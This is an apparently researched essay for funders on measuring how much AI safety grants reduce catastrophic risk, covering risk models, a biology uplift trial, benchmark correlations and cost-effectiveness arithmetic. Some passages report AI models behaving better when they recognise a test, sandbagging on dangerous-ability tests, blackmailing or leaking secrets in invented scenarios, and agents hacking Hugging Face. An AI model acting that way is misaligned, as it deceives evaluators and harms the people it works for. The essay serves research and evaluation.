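AI models are a cheap source of extra survey responses. Kauk asked 241 language models the survey question and got a median answer of 10%, with the middle 90% of answers between 3.5% and 15.8%. This range is much narrower than the researchers', but the models' answers are probably not better information. Kauk thinks they largely reflect an average of what people have written, and 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. A funder who used these answers would be counting the same human opinions again.

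### Calculating the risk step by step

A risk model breaks an attack into steps and estimates each one. The most developed method for AI comes from SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out a version of it. Analysts first choose scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack. For each scenario they estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability of success at each stage, and the damage from a successful attack. These first estimates assume a world with little or no AI. The analysts then choose indicators, such as a model's score on a cybersecurity test, and ask experts how much a given score would change each estimate. Finally, a computer draws a random value for each input from its range, repeats this many thousands of times,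 and calculates the range of possible damage.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that 20 criminal groups each attack hospitals' computers five times a year. An attack has four stages, with success rates of 50%, 20%, 40% and 50%, so 2% of attacks succeed. Two of the 100 attacks a year then get through, and at $50 million each the expected damage is $100 million. Now suppose an AI model lets each group attack ten times a year and raises the success rate of the second stage from 20% to 30%:

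20 × 10 × (0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5) × $50 million = $300 million a year

A safeguard that brought the second stage back to 20% would save $100 million a year.

Errors in the inputs multiply as well, which weakens the estimate. Suppose that, for each of the seven inputs, the experts are 90% sure their estimate is within a factor of two of the true value. If the errors are independent, the 90% range for the damage runs from about $50 million to $1.9 billion. The range would be even wider if the same experts were too pessimistic about every step.

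The model estimates proportions more reliably than totals. The safeguard cuts the damage by a third whether there are 20 criminal groups or 200, because the proportion depends only on the change in the second stage. A funder can therefore have some confidence that a project would remove a third of the risk in one scenario, even with very little idea how large that risk is. The funder would still need an estimate of the total risk in that scenario to express the reduction in basis points.

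SaferAI has applied its method mainly to cyberattacks, where it measures harm in dollars. Its companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), reports a study of how much AI helps attackers, in which only nine cybersecurity experts took part. Language models produced further estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. This is a sensible use of scarce experts, but Kauk's results suggest that agreement between language models deserves little weight.

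Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have few outcomes to check their models against, because there is little data on harm that AI has been shown to cause. They argue that numerical estimates are still useful because people can see when they are wrong. If a model predicts that AI will increase cyber losses tenfold and losses hardly change, analysts know they have to revise it. This works for frequent harms, but a model of a one-off epidemic could be badly wrong for decades before anyone noticed.

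Biological risk models currently depend on expert judgement at the most important step. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert thought the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of performance, such as matching teams of experts on a virology troubleshooting test. This fivefold increase rests on the assumption that a model which does well on such a test would also help someone do laboratory work, which researchers can check by experiment.

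### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had almost no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The companies' safety classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, were off.

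The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, without protocols or a teacher. Their five tasks were to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce an adeno-associated virus (a type used in gene therapy) and measure RNA. Together the tasks resemble the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, and the middle three formed the core sequence of tasks. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group each came from.

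Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core sequence (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on individual tasks. 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

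So few people finished that the main comparison was not very informative. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore combined the results from all the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. So AI might have slightly lowered a novice's chance of success, but it probably didn't triple it.

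Before the trial, someone could reasonably have argued that mid-2025 models would turn novices into competent virologists within a summer. That now looks unlikely, but finding this out took a great deal of work. At the average attendance of 37 sessions, the participants spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory. At an illustrative $30 an hour, their pay would have come to nearly $700,000, excluding staff, equipment and materials.

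A more precise answer would need a much larger trial. To detect a true rise from 6.6% to 9.2% in the share of people who complete the sequence, which is the same 1.4-fold effect, a trial would need about 1,640 people in each group, more than twenty times as many as took part.

All this effort covered only one step in one pathway. Hong and colleagues supplied the materials and the laboratory, which an attacker would have to obtain. Participants also practised the tasks separately instead of taking one virus through the whole process. Because the classifiers were off, the trial couldn't show how much protection they give. A funder interested in safeguards would want a third group that used the models with their ordinary protections on.

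The results also went out of date quickly. Participants got access to GPT-5 with about two weeks of the trial left, and to Claude Opus 4.1 with four days left. By the time the paper appeared in February 2026, the trial was six months old, and by that autumn both companies offered much more capable models. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case, because the models and people's skill in using them will improve. A funder that wanted current figures would have to repeat the trial every year or so, at similar cost.

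### Testing the models

Testing a model is much cheaper than running a laboratory trial. The tester gives the model a set of tasks and gets a score, often within a day. However, a high score need not mean high risk, and the laboratory trial shows why. The models had outperformed experts on written biology tests, but experts wrote the questions in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask or notice when the answer is wrong.

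Tests are better at comparing two versions of the same system. If a funder pays for a filter that blocks dangerous questions, the developers can put the same questions to the model with and without the filter. They need about 3,200 questions for each version to detect a rise from 90% to 92% in the share blocked. This measures the filter's effect only on those questions, and attackers will try different ones.

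A model may also behave differently because it is in a test. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They found that the share of cases in which a model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one experimental training run. Models took fewer covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, when their reasoning treated the situation as a test.

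This can make a model's behaviour appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model breaks the rules in 10% of cases where its reasoning doesn't identify a test, and never when it does. If the share of tests it identifies rises from 2% to 20.6%, the measured rate of rule-breaking falls from 9.8% to 7.9%. A funder would see misbehaviour drop by almost a fifth, although the model's conduct in ordinary use had not changed. The true figures might be better or worse, since a model can presumably recognise a test without writing that down.

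A related problem is sandbagging, where a model does worse than it could on a test of dangerous abilities. *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), a call for research proposals from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, suggests that researchers can partly address this in models whose weights are public by retraining them to be as dangerous as possible and testing them again. If the ability comes back easily, the original training had only hidden it. The call also lists as an open problem how to estimate marginal risk, meaning the harmful abilities a model adds to those already available.

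Newer models can also become too capable for existing tests to measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its current tasks can't give reliable measurements above that level. If the next model could do tasks that take a person a week, METR's existing tasks might not distinguish it from one limited to two-day tasks.

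The measure can also change when the models do not. METR corrected its statistical method in March 2026, which reduced its estimates of recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. A funder that had tied payments to this measure would have needed to recalculate all the earlier values. It would also need to do so whenever testers replace tasks that have become too easy with harder ones.

### Counting incidents

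Counts of real incidents avoid the problem of artificial tests and can be useful for common harms. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025, about double the $10.3 billion of 2022. But the total doesn't isolate the losses that AI caused. It also includes only losses that victims reported, so it could rise because more victims came forward.

Forecasts of the same figure show how hard it would be to detect a grant's effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects reported losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. A project that prevented $1 billion of losses that year would be an extraordinary success, but nobody could detect it in the total when the two forecasts differ by $24 billion.

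Detailed records can still show how attacks work. Murray and colleagues describe an analysis by Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. The analysts looked for the steps that take attackers the most effort and measured how much AI reduced that effort. Such an analysis can help a funder choose which step to defend, though it doesn't give the overall probability of a disaster.

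For catastrophes the count is zero, which is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If no deliberate epidemic has killed a million people in 50 years, and the annual risk was constant throughout, this record rules out only an annual risk above about 6% at the usual 95% confidence level. The risk in the worked example averages 0.2% a year, one-thirtieth of that. A funder would need about 740,000 years of records with the grants, and as many without them, to show from the number of attacks alone that the grants had cut the risk to 0.18%.

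Smaller disasters are more frequent, but still too rare to be used to detect a change in risk over a few years. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031, so a five-year programme would most likely end without such an event.

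Near misses offer more data, but someone has to judge how serious each one was. Christiano thinks the agents that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, except that they lacked the ambition to take over and didn't treat people as obstacles. A simple tally would miss that similarity because it would record only one computer break-in and no deaths.

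### Working out what caused a change

Even if a funder could measure the risk exactly, it would still have to work out how much of any change was due to its grants, because AI capabilities, regulation and other people's projects also affect the risk.

In the example of the foundation with the 1% baseline, the true risk after two years might be 1.3%. One explanation (again with invented numbers) is that more capable models added 0.6 points, while a new law cut 0.15, other funders' projects cut 0.07, and the foundation's grants cut 0.08. Another is that the models added only 0.52 points, the law and the other funders had the same effects, and the foundation achieved nothing. Both give 1.3%, so the foundation can't tell from the total whether it came close to its target, as in the first case, or wasted its money, as in the second.

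The other influences are also much larger than the effect the foundation is trying to detect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, the median expert's estimate for 2030 rises from 0.08% under slow AI progress to 1% under rapid progress, a difference about nine times the foundation's planned reduction. Governments can also change the risk suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the United States suspended access by foreign nationals to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. A funder evaluating a project on the misuse of those models would have had to separate the project's effect from the suspension's.

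Some projects only work together. Suppose a foundation pays for a test of dangerous biological abilities and a government passes a law that requires companies to use it. The law would have no effect without the test, and companies would ignore the test if the law didn't require it. If the two together lower the risk by 0.1 points, the foundation and the government can each truthfully claim that the reduction would not have happened without them, and adding their claims gives 0.2 points. Funders should therefore not add together the counterfactual impact that each grantee reports.

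Medical researchers test whether a treatment caused an outcome by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. A funder can't test its effect on catastrophic risk this way because there is only one world to observe, but it can test parts of a pathway. For example, a company could switch on a new filter for a random half of its users, or a programme that trains hospitals in cybersecurity could start with a random half and compare the number of cyber break-ins in each group. These comparisons work because any new AI model or law affects both halves.

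Funders are therefore least able to measure the quantities they care about most. The table gives the size of change each kind of study could detect.

| Quantity | Change a study could detect | What it can guide |
|---|---|---|
| Share of dangerous test questions a filter blocks | From 90% to 92%, with 3,200 questions per version | Which filter to fund or improve |
| Novices' success at laboratory work | From 6.6% to about 17%, at 73% power, with 153 people | Whether AI help at this step is large enough to need urgent defences |
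| Break-ins at organisations in a randomised programme | From 20% to 15% a year, with about 900 organisations in each half (illustrative rates) | Whether to expand the programme |
| Researchers' average estimate of extinction risk | About 2.5 points, with 1,321 people in each survey | Rough priorities between risks |
| Probability of a catastrophe | No realistic study could detect a change of 0.1 points | Judgement only |

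Rough priorities are still useful. If experts consistently thought one danger a hundred times more likely than another, a funder would have reason to look at the more likely one first, even if every estimate was doubtful. But a gap as small as that between estimated reductions of 0.12 and 0.10 points would be no reason to prefer one project over another, because a slightly different panel of experts could easily reverse the order.

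## Separating risk reduction from general capability progress

A safety grant can add to the risk, because some projects make AI models more capable in general. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or its developer loses control of it. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) called this side effect a capability externality in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*.

Safety benefits and new risks often come from the same change to a model. Suppose a developer trains a model to follow instructions more closely. The model is then safer for a hospital that forbids it to alter patient records, because the hospital can rely on it more. It is also a better product, which brings in money to build a more powerful model. But it will also follow a criminal's instructions more closely if the criminal gets past its safeguards.

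### The dispute over human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard disputed case. People choose the better of two answers from a model, over many pairs. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these choices to predict which answer a person would prefer. The developer then trains the first model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind that included Paul Christiano used this method to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, using about 900 human comparisons instead of a formula for a good backflip. This mattered for safety because people find it hard to write down exactly what they want, and a system that pursues a badly written goal can do something nobody wanted. OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained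 this way to those of ordinary GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. It also used the method to train ChatGPT, released that November.

Critics think training AI models on people's preferences did more for the industry than for safety. A few months before ChatGPT appeared, Hendrycks and Mazeika warned that when those preferences concern tasks such as summarising and writing code, the training can amount to making a model more intelligent, because users prefer smarter models. They suggested that researchers instead model things people have always valued, such as friendship and knowledge.

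Christiano has defended work on reinforcement learning from human feedback by arguing that it probably sped up the industry only a little, because companies could have made chatbots usable in other ways, such as training them on examples of good answers. He also argues that researchers had to try the simplest way of supervising a model before they could learn where that approach fails. Another defence is that a model's abilities may carry over to new situations when its goals do not, so someone has to work on the goals even if today's tests can't measure the two separately.

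Both sides can accept that the method made models more useful, but they disagree about what would have happened without it. If another company would have released a good chatbot three months later, the method shortened the world's time to prepare by at most three months. The loss was much larger if ChatGPT's success started a race that would otherwise have begun years later. Nobody can directly test which of these is true. Funders haven't abandoned this kind of work. Berger and Oehlsen list training models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless" among the research Coefficient Giving finds valuable.

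### Questions about a single project

A funder can at least ask about the side effects before it pays. Hendrycks and Mazeika wrote a questionnaire for researchers, and six of its fifteen questions concern the balance between safety and capabilities. Suppose a university team wants $600,000 to train a model that finds faults in computer code written by other AI systems, so that a company could catch an AI system planting a security hole. (The project is invented.)

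| Question, shortened | Answer for the code checker |
|---|---|
| How does the work improve safety more than general capabilities? | It could catch sabotage that human reviewers miss |
| How might it speed up capabilities or bring on catastrophic risks sooner? | A company could use the checker's verdicts to train better coding models |
| Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers already work on? | Yes, finding bugs |
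| Does it help with general goals such as reasoning, planning or efficiency? | Yes, reasoning about code |
| In people, does general cognitive ability strongly predict this skill? | Probably |
| Does safety improve along with, or because of, other capabilities? | Yes, if the team's plan is to train a more capable programmer |

The answers are a poor result for a safety project, but they don't prove that it would do harm, and they suggest how to improve it. The team could take an existing model, train it only on code in which someone has deliberately hidden a security hole, and report its scores for catching hidden holes and for ordinary programming before and after the training. If the score for catching holes rose from 40% to 60% and the programming score stayed at 70%, the funder would have good evidence of a safety gain with little effect on general capability. If the programming score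 also rose, to 80%, the funder would have to decide whether the safety gain justified the added capability. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend this pair of measurements for any project that claims to improve safety.

Hendrycks and Mazeika's worked examples show how much depends on who fills in the form. One covers adversarial training, in which developers train an image classifier on pictures altered to fool it. This makes the classifier harder to fool but less accurate on normal pictures and much more expensive to train, so the method passes easily. Another covers Jiminy Cricket, a set of 25 text adventure games for testing whether an AI agent behaves morally. Hendrycks and Mazeika had helped write the Jiminy Cricket paper, but they still admit on its sheet that the team made a popular software library run language models faster, which helped capabilities research a little. They excuse this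 because similar tools already existed. An applicant who needs the money has less reason to be frank, so a funder should ask somebody else to look for the side effects.

Hendrycks and Mazeika also argue that safety researchers do not need to advance capabilities to study the dangers of advanced systems, because plenty of other people are already advancing them and safety researchers can wait and use the results. This argument is usually right for a small university team, but it is less convincing for a laboratory that needs access to a leading model before anyone releases one.

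### Testing the benchmarks

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tried to replace this sort of argument with a statistic. They define "safetywashing" as presenting capability gains as progress on safety, and they wanted to know which safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) make it easy.

The researchers began with 26 chat models and 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, including tests of school mathematics and medical knowledge. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that hard and easy tests were on the same scale.

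Next they reduced the 12 columns to one capability score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the columns that varies most between models. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so this sum accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the table. The squares of the weights must add up to 1. If all 12 tests had the same weight, each weight would be about 0.29, and a model one standard deviation above average on every test would score about 3.5. Mixtral 8x22B, a large model at the time, scored 4.85, and a very small Qwen model scored −7.56.

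They then ranked the models on each safety benchmark, with the safest first, and compared this ranking with the one for capability. Spearman's correlation does this using the difference *d* between each model's two ranks:

correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. Four of them differ by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the rank correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite rankings give −1. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison using the computing power that went into training each model, where they could estimate it, and mostly got similar results.

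To judge what counts as a high correlation, the researchers measured how closely capability benchmarks correlated with each other, and found an average of about 0.68. A safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities at a similar level is therefore hard to distinguish from another capability test. They treated correlations below 0.4 as low.

| What the safety benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
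|---|---|
| Understanding long passages, used in research on supervising advanced AI (QuALITY) | 0.89 |
| Knowledge of everyday moral norms (ETHICS) | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 |
| Giving answers people would prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 |
| Winning users' votes against other chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 0.62 |
| Treating groups equally in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 0.33 |
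| Resisting "jailbreaks", prompts people write to get round safeguards | −0.31 |
| Behaving well in text adventure games (MACHIAVELLI) | −0.50 |
| Not simply repeating the user's opinion (Sycophancy) | −0.67 |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −0.88 |

About half of the benchmarks correlated highly with capability, including the two about human preferences. The result for those two supports critics of RLHF to the extent that developers judge the method by such scores. The results for morality differ sharply between tests. More capable models are better at identifying what people consider wrong, but they are also more likely to tell users what they want to hear. The last row is less surprising, since a model with more knowledge of biology will also have more knowledge of dangerous biology.

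Sometimes a better formula can separate safety from capability within the same test. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. A common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between the stated confidence and the result (1 if right, 0 if wrong), so lower is better. Suppose one model always says it is 60% sure and is right 60% of the time, while another always says it is 99% sure and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated but gets a Brier score of 0.24. The second is overconfident but gets 0.098, because the Brier score also rewards accuracy. Measuring only the gap between confidence and accuracy gives 0 for the first model and 0.09 for the second, which correctly ranks the first as better calibrated. Across the language models, Ren and colleagues found that the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with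 0.20 for the gap measure.

The main lesson for funders is that a grant to improve a safety score may achieve very little if the score rises whenever companies build a bigger model, because they will probably raise it anyway. Ren and colleagues advise researchers to prefer problems that will persist or get worse as models grow. They also warn that researchers have an incentive to describe capabilities work as safety work when they apply for grants. A funder could ask applicants who propose a new safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability, which takes little work once the models have results on both sets of tests.

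### Newer measurements

All the models in the 2024 study are now obsolete, and most of the later evidence comes from different benchmarks. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) separates honesty from accuracy by checking whether a model under pressure contradicts the beliefs it states without pressure. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with honesty. This agrees with the earlier finding that knowledge and conduct can move in opposite directions.

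Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, give mixed results. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how readily agents take up dangerous abilities, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between models' safety and users' ratings of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among both the highest-rated and the least safe models. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests computer-operating agents on long tasks, found that safety rose with the ability to follow instructions. However, it excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, and the trend was clearest among proprietary models, which may also have had more safety training.

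*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the newer studies, also shows how small samples can mislead. The researchers ran four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Results from seven models suggested a trade-off between recognising harmless behaviour and avoiding harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02. When the researchers drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

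The choice of score also affected how closely a benchmark tracked general capability. R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, requires a model to read records of an agent's actions and identify which were unsafe. Its usual score had a correlation of 0.76 with MMLU, a general knowledge test, but the share of harmless records that a model correctly called harmless had a correlation of only 0.16. A funder could therefore conclude from the same data that R-Judge measures safety or that it measures capability, depending on the score used. The usual score is flawed in any case, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

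Wang and colleagues also tested whether models would blackmail people or leak secrets in invented scenarios. More capable models tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models, but this weakened to −0.16 when the sample grew to 40. Models with similar knowledge scores behaved differently depending on which organisation had made them. This gives funders some reason to think that safety isn't simply a by-product of scale, though it doesn't prove that developers' choices caused the difference.

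The 2024 figures have the same weakness. With 26 models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.7, by the usual approximation. Many of the models also came from the same families, so they were not 26 independent cases. A funder can use the 0.4 cut-off to help decide what to question, but shouldn't use it to choose which projects get money.

### What a correlation cannot show

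A project can improve safety even when safety scores correlate strongly with capability across models. For example, if five models, each more capable than the last, score 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on a safety benchmark, the rank correlation between safety and capability is 1. If a project then adds five points to every model's safety score without changing its capabilities, the correlation is still 1. Detecting the project's effect requires comparing the same model with and without the project's method.

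Ren and colleagues know that researchers can hold the model constant, but doubt that this norm would last once a benchmark became popular, because improving the model is the easy way to raise the score. This worry is reasonable for companies' advertising, but a funder can refuse to pay for results that don't include a comparison with the model held constant.

The correlation also ignores how much scores rise. If the weakest model scored 50 and the strongest 52, the correlation could still be 1, even though a bigger model would barely help and a targeted project might help a great deal. Ren and colleagues mention a benchmark's "slope" alongside its correlation. However, when *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarised the study on the LessWrong forum, commenter nostalgebraist objected that the study's methods section never defined the term.

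The study concludes that alignment theory, which reasons from imagined disasters back to research problems, is a counterproductive guide for machine learning research. The data can't support this, because they cover only problems that already had a popular benchmark and leave out areas such as transparency that had none. A low correlation with capability doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful either, as Ren and colleagues say. For example, a test of whether models prefer cats to dogs would probably have a low correlation too.

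### Getting the defences first

A project that advances both safety and capability can still be worthwhile if it advances safety more. This is the idea behind differential technological development, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2002 for speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon later widened it to ideas in general. The AI Alignment Forum's entry on *Differential intellectual progress* quotes their definition, "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress".

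Whether a project reduces risk depends on how much it speeds up defences relative to the dangers they address. Suppose a dangerous ability will appear in three years and a good defence against it in four, leaving the world exposed for a year. A project that brings the defence forward by six months and the danger by two would shorten the exposure to eight months. If it brought the danger forward by eight months instead, the exposure would grow to fourteen months, even though the defence would still arrive six months earlier.

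Thinking Machines Lab has suggested a way to measure something similar in a single experiment. In August 2026 it offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for Tinker, its service for retraining models. Among other projects, it proposed training a model in defensive skills, such as finding and repairing software weaknesses, and then measuring how much the training helped defenders and how much it helped attackers. For example, if the model's success at repairing weaknesses rose from 40% to 55% and its success at breaking into systems rose from 30% to 34%, the gain for defence would be 11 percentage points larger than the gain for attack.

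This is a good thing to ask for, though the company lists it as one of several promising directions and doesn't require it of every applicant. The result needs careful interpretation, because a point on a repair test may not be worth the same as a point on an attack test, and one successful attack can matter more than many repairs. The training may also have only hidden the offensive skill, so the team would need to check whether retraining brings it back.

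### Calculating the net effect

To compare such a project with others, a funder would have to express both effects in the same unit. Suppose a project lowers the probability of catastrophe by 5 basis points but also brings dangerous capabilities forward by 10 days, and each day costs 0.3 basis points because the world has less time to prepare. (All three figures are illustrative.)

net reduction = 5 − (10 × 0.3) = 2 basis points

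The project is still worth considering, but its net benefit is less than half of what the applicant might claim. That benefit falls to zero if the project accelerates capability progress by just under 17 days, or if each day of acceleration adds 0.5 basis points to the risk of catastrophe. Beyond either point, the project makes a catastrophe more likely.

| Cost per day, basis points | Net effect of the project |
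|---|---|
| 0.03 | Risk falls by 4.7 |
| 0.3 | Risk falls by 2 |
| 0.5 | No change |
| 1 | Risk rises by 5 |

A funder could estimate how many days of capability progress a by-product is worth from the size of the technical advance. If developers' training methods become three times as efficient every year, a by-product that makes training 3% more efficient is worth about ten days. That assumes the leading developers all adopt it and nobody would have found it soon anyway. If it stays inside one company that is behind its rivals, or another team is about to publish the same technique, the number may be close to zero.

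The risk added by each lost day of preparation is much harder to estimate because it depends on how well people would use the time. If the total risk is 10%, or 1,000 basis points, an estimate of 0.3 basis points a day implies that another year of preparation would remove about 11% of the risk. Somebody who thinks safety research is progressing quickly, and that governments would use the year to pass good laws, might say 30%, while somebody who expects governments to waste it might say 1%. A delay could even increase the risk if it let a less careful developer take the lead.

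The disagreement over the total risk often doesn't change whether a project is worth doing. Someone who puts the risk at 1% instead of 10% should usually lower their estimates of both the project's benefit and the value of the lost time, because each has less risk to remove. If both fall by nine tenths, the project removes 0.5 basis points of risk and adds 0.3 through the lost days, so it is still worth doing. A project reduces risk overall if it removes a larger share of the risk than the lost days would have.

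A funder that is unsure of the added risk per day should average over the possible values instead of using the middle one. Suppose it thinks 0.03, 0.3 and 1 basis point a day are equally likely. The middle value gives a net risk reduction of 2 basis points, but the average, about 0.44 a day, gives a net reduction of only 0.6 basis points. If the highest value were 1.5, the average would be about 0.61 a day and the project would increase risk in expectation. The decision then depends mostly on how much weight the funder gives the pessimistic case.

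The calculation is therefore more useful for sorting projects into groups than for ranking them. A grant to improve the security of a company's stored model weights brings capabilities forward by roughly zero days, so the funder can ignore the estimated harm from each day of acceleration. The value of a grant to make models better at long reasoning, on the grounds that their reasoning will then be easier to check, depends almost entirely on that estimate.

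### Funding safety and progress together

Some people think it is a mistake to treat capability progress as a downside. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to build "Scientist AI", a system that would monitor and restrain AI agents. LawZero has secured C$300 million from the Canadian and German governments, according to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site. The money will pay for more researchers, a Berlin office and computing infrastructure in Canada. Bengio said in the announcement that "safety is itself a core capability" and that scientific innovation and public safety "can and must advance together".

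A monitor like the one LawZero is building has to be capable enough to understand what advanced AI agents are doing. But such a system would probably be valuable for other purposes too, and LawZero is buying a lot of computing power to build it. Whether the project lowers the risk overall depends on how much its methods help people who want to build more powerful agents. LawZero's nonprofit structure, which it says will insulate it from market and government pressures, may help to limit that effect.

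Coefficient Giving funds both scientific progress and the reduction of catastrophic risks, and sees less conflict between them than the subtraction above might suggest. Berger and Oehlsen, in *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, argue that safety often helps a technology spread. Self-driving cars became useful largely by becoming safer, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned the American public against nuclear power. Progress can also make new defences possible. For example, scientists can now look for a wide range of unknown pathogens in sewage because machines that read genetic material became fast and cheap.

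However, funding both doesn't mean funding general AI capabilities. Berger and Oehlsen note that companies already have very strong commercial reasons to develop those, so Coefficient looks for gains that the market neglects. For example, it has funded David Baker's work on using AI to design vaccines.

Where the two aims conflict, Coefficient has tried to balance them across a set of grants. It funds "metascience", the study of how to do science better, which could speed up medicine but also make engineered pandemics more likely. It therefore devotes about 20% of this portfolio to work that should improve biosecurity, and believes this makes the portfolio as a whole good for biosecurity. Whether 20% is enough depends on how effective that work is. If each dollar in the other 80% adds one unit of biological risk, each dollar in the 20% must remove more than four for the portfolio to reduce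 risk overall. Berger and Oehlsen give no such figures, and they describe this part of the portfolio as directionally positive but not optimised for biosecurity.

Their colleagues also disagree about the size of the danger. Matt Clancy, who leads the fund behind the metascience grants, compared the health and income benefits of science with the harm that forecasters expected from new technological dangers. The benefits were much larger if he excluded the most extreme risks. Coefficient's biosecurity team thinks the forecasts he used badly underestimate the biological risks of the coming decades.

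The same argument about markets leads to a stricter rule, that charities should not pay for work companies will fund anyway. This would exclude much of the research that makes chatbots more helpful, even if the applicant calls it alignment. The rule is a good default because such grants usually have little counterfactual impact. But a company may do the work too late or keep the results to itself. It may also test its own product less strictly than an outsider would, so a charity can have good reason to pay for an independent test even if the company has already run one.

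The rule also tends to favour methods that companies don't want to use. For example, Hendrycks and Mazeika report that most real-world image classifiers leave out adversarial training because of its drawbacks. A grant for such a method may need a second step in its theory of change, either a law that requires companies to use the method or further research to reduce its drawbacks enough that they choose to use it.

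## Comparing projects by risk reduced per dollar

A funder usually finds more projects that seem to lower a risk than it can pay for. The most direct way to choose between them is to estimate how much each would lower the probability of catastrophe, and divide its cost by that amount. The estimate multiplies five numbers:

risk reduced = total risk × the pathway's share of it × chance that the project succeeds × fraction of the pathway it removes if it does × part that would not have happened anyway

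Suppose a group asks a foundation for $10 million to persuade DNA synthesis companies to check every order for dangerous sequences. (All figures are illustrative.) The foundation puts the total risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% and thinks AI-assisted epidemics account for 10% of that. It gives the campaign a 5% chance of success. Success would remove 20% of the epidemic risk, but there is a 50% chance that governments would have required the checks anyway.

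0.10 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.00005

A $10 million grant that reduces risk by half a basis point costs $20 million per basis point. If the project also sped up AI capabilities, the foundation would have to subtract the added risk from the reduction before calculating the cost per basis point. At $20 million per basis point, a reduction of 10 basis points would cost $200 million, provided the foundation could find twenty such projects that didn't duplicate each other.

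The foundation guessed all five inputs. The table shows what happens if the first four are each wrong by a factor of three in the same direction.

| Input | All too high | Best guess | All too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total risk | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
| Share from AI-assisted epidemics | 3.3% | 10% | 30% |
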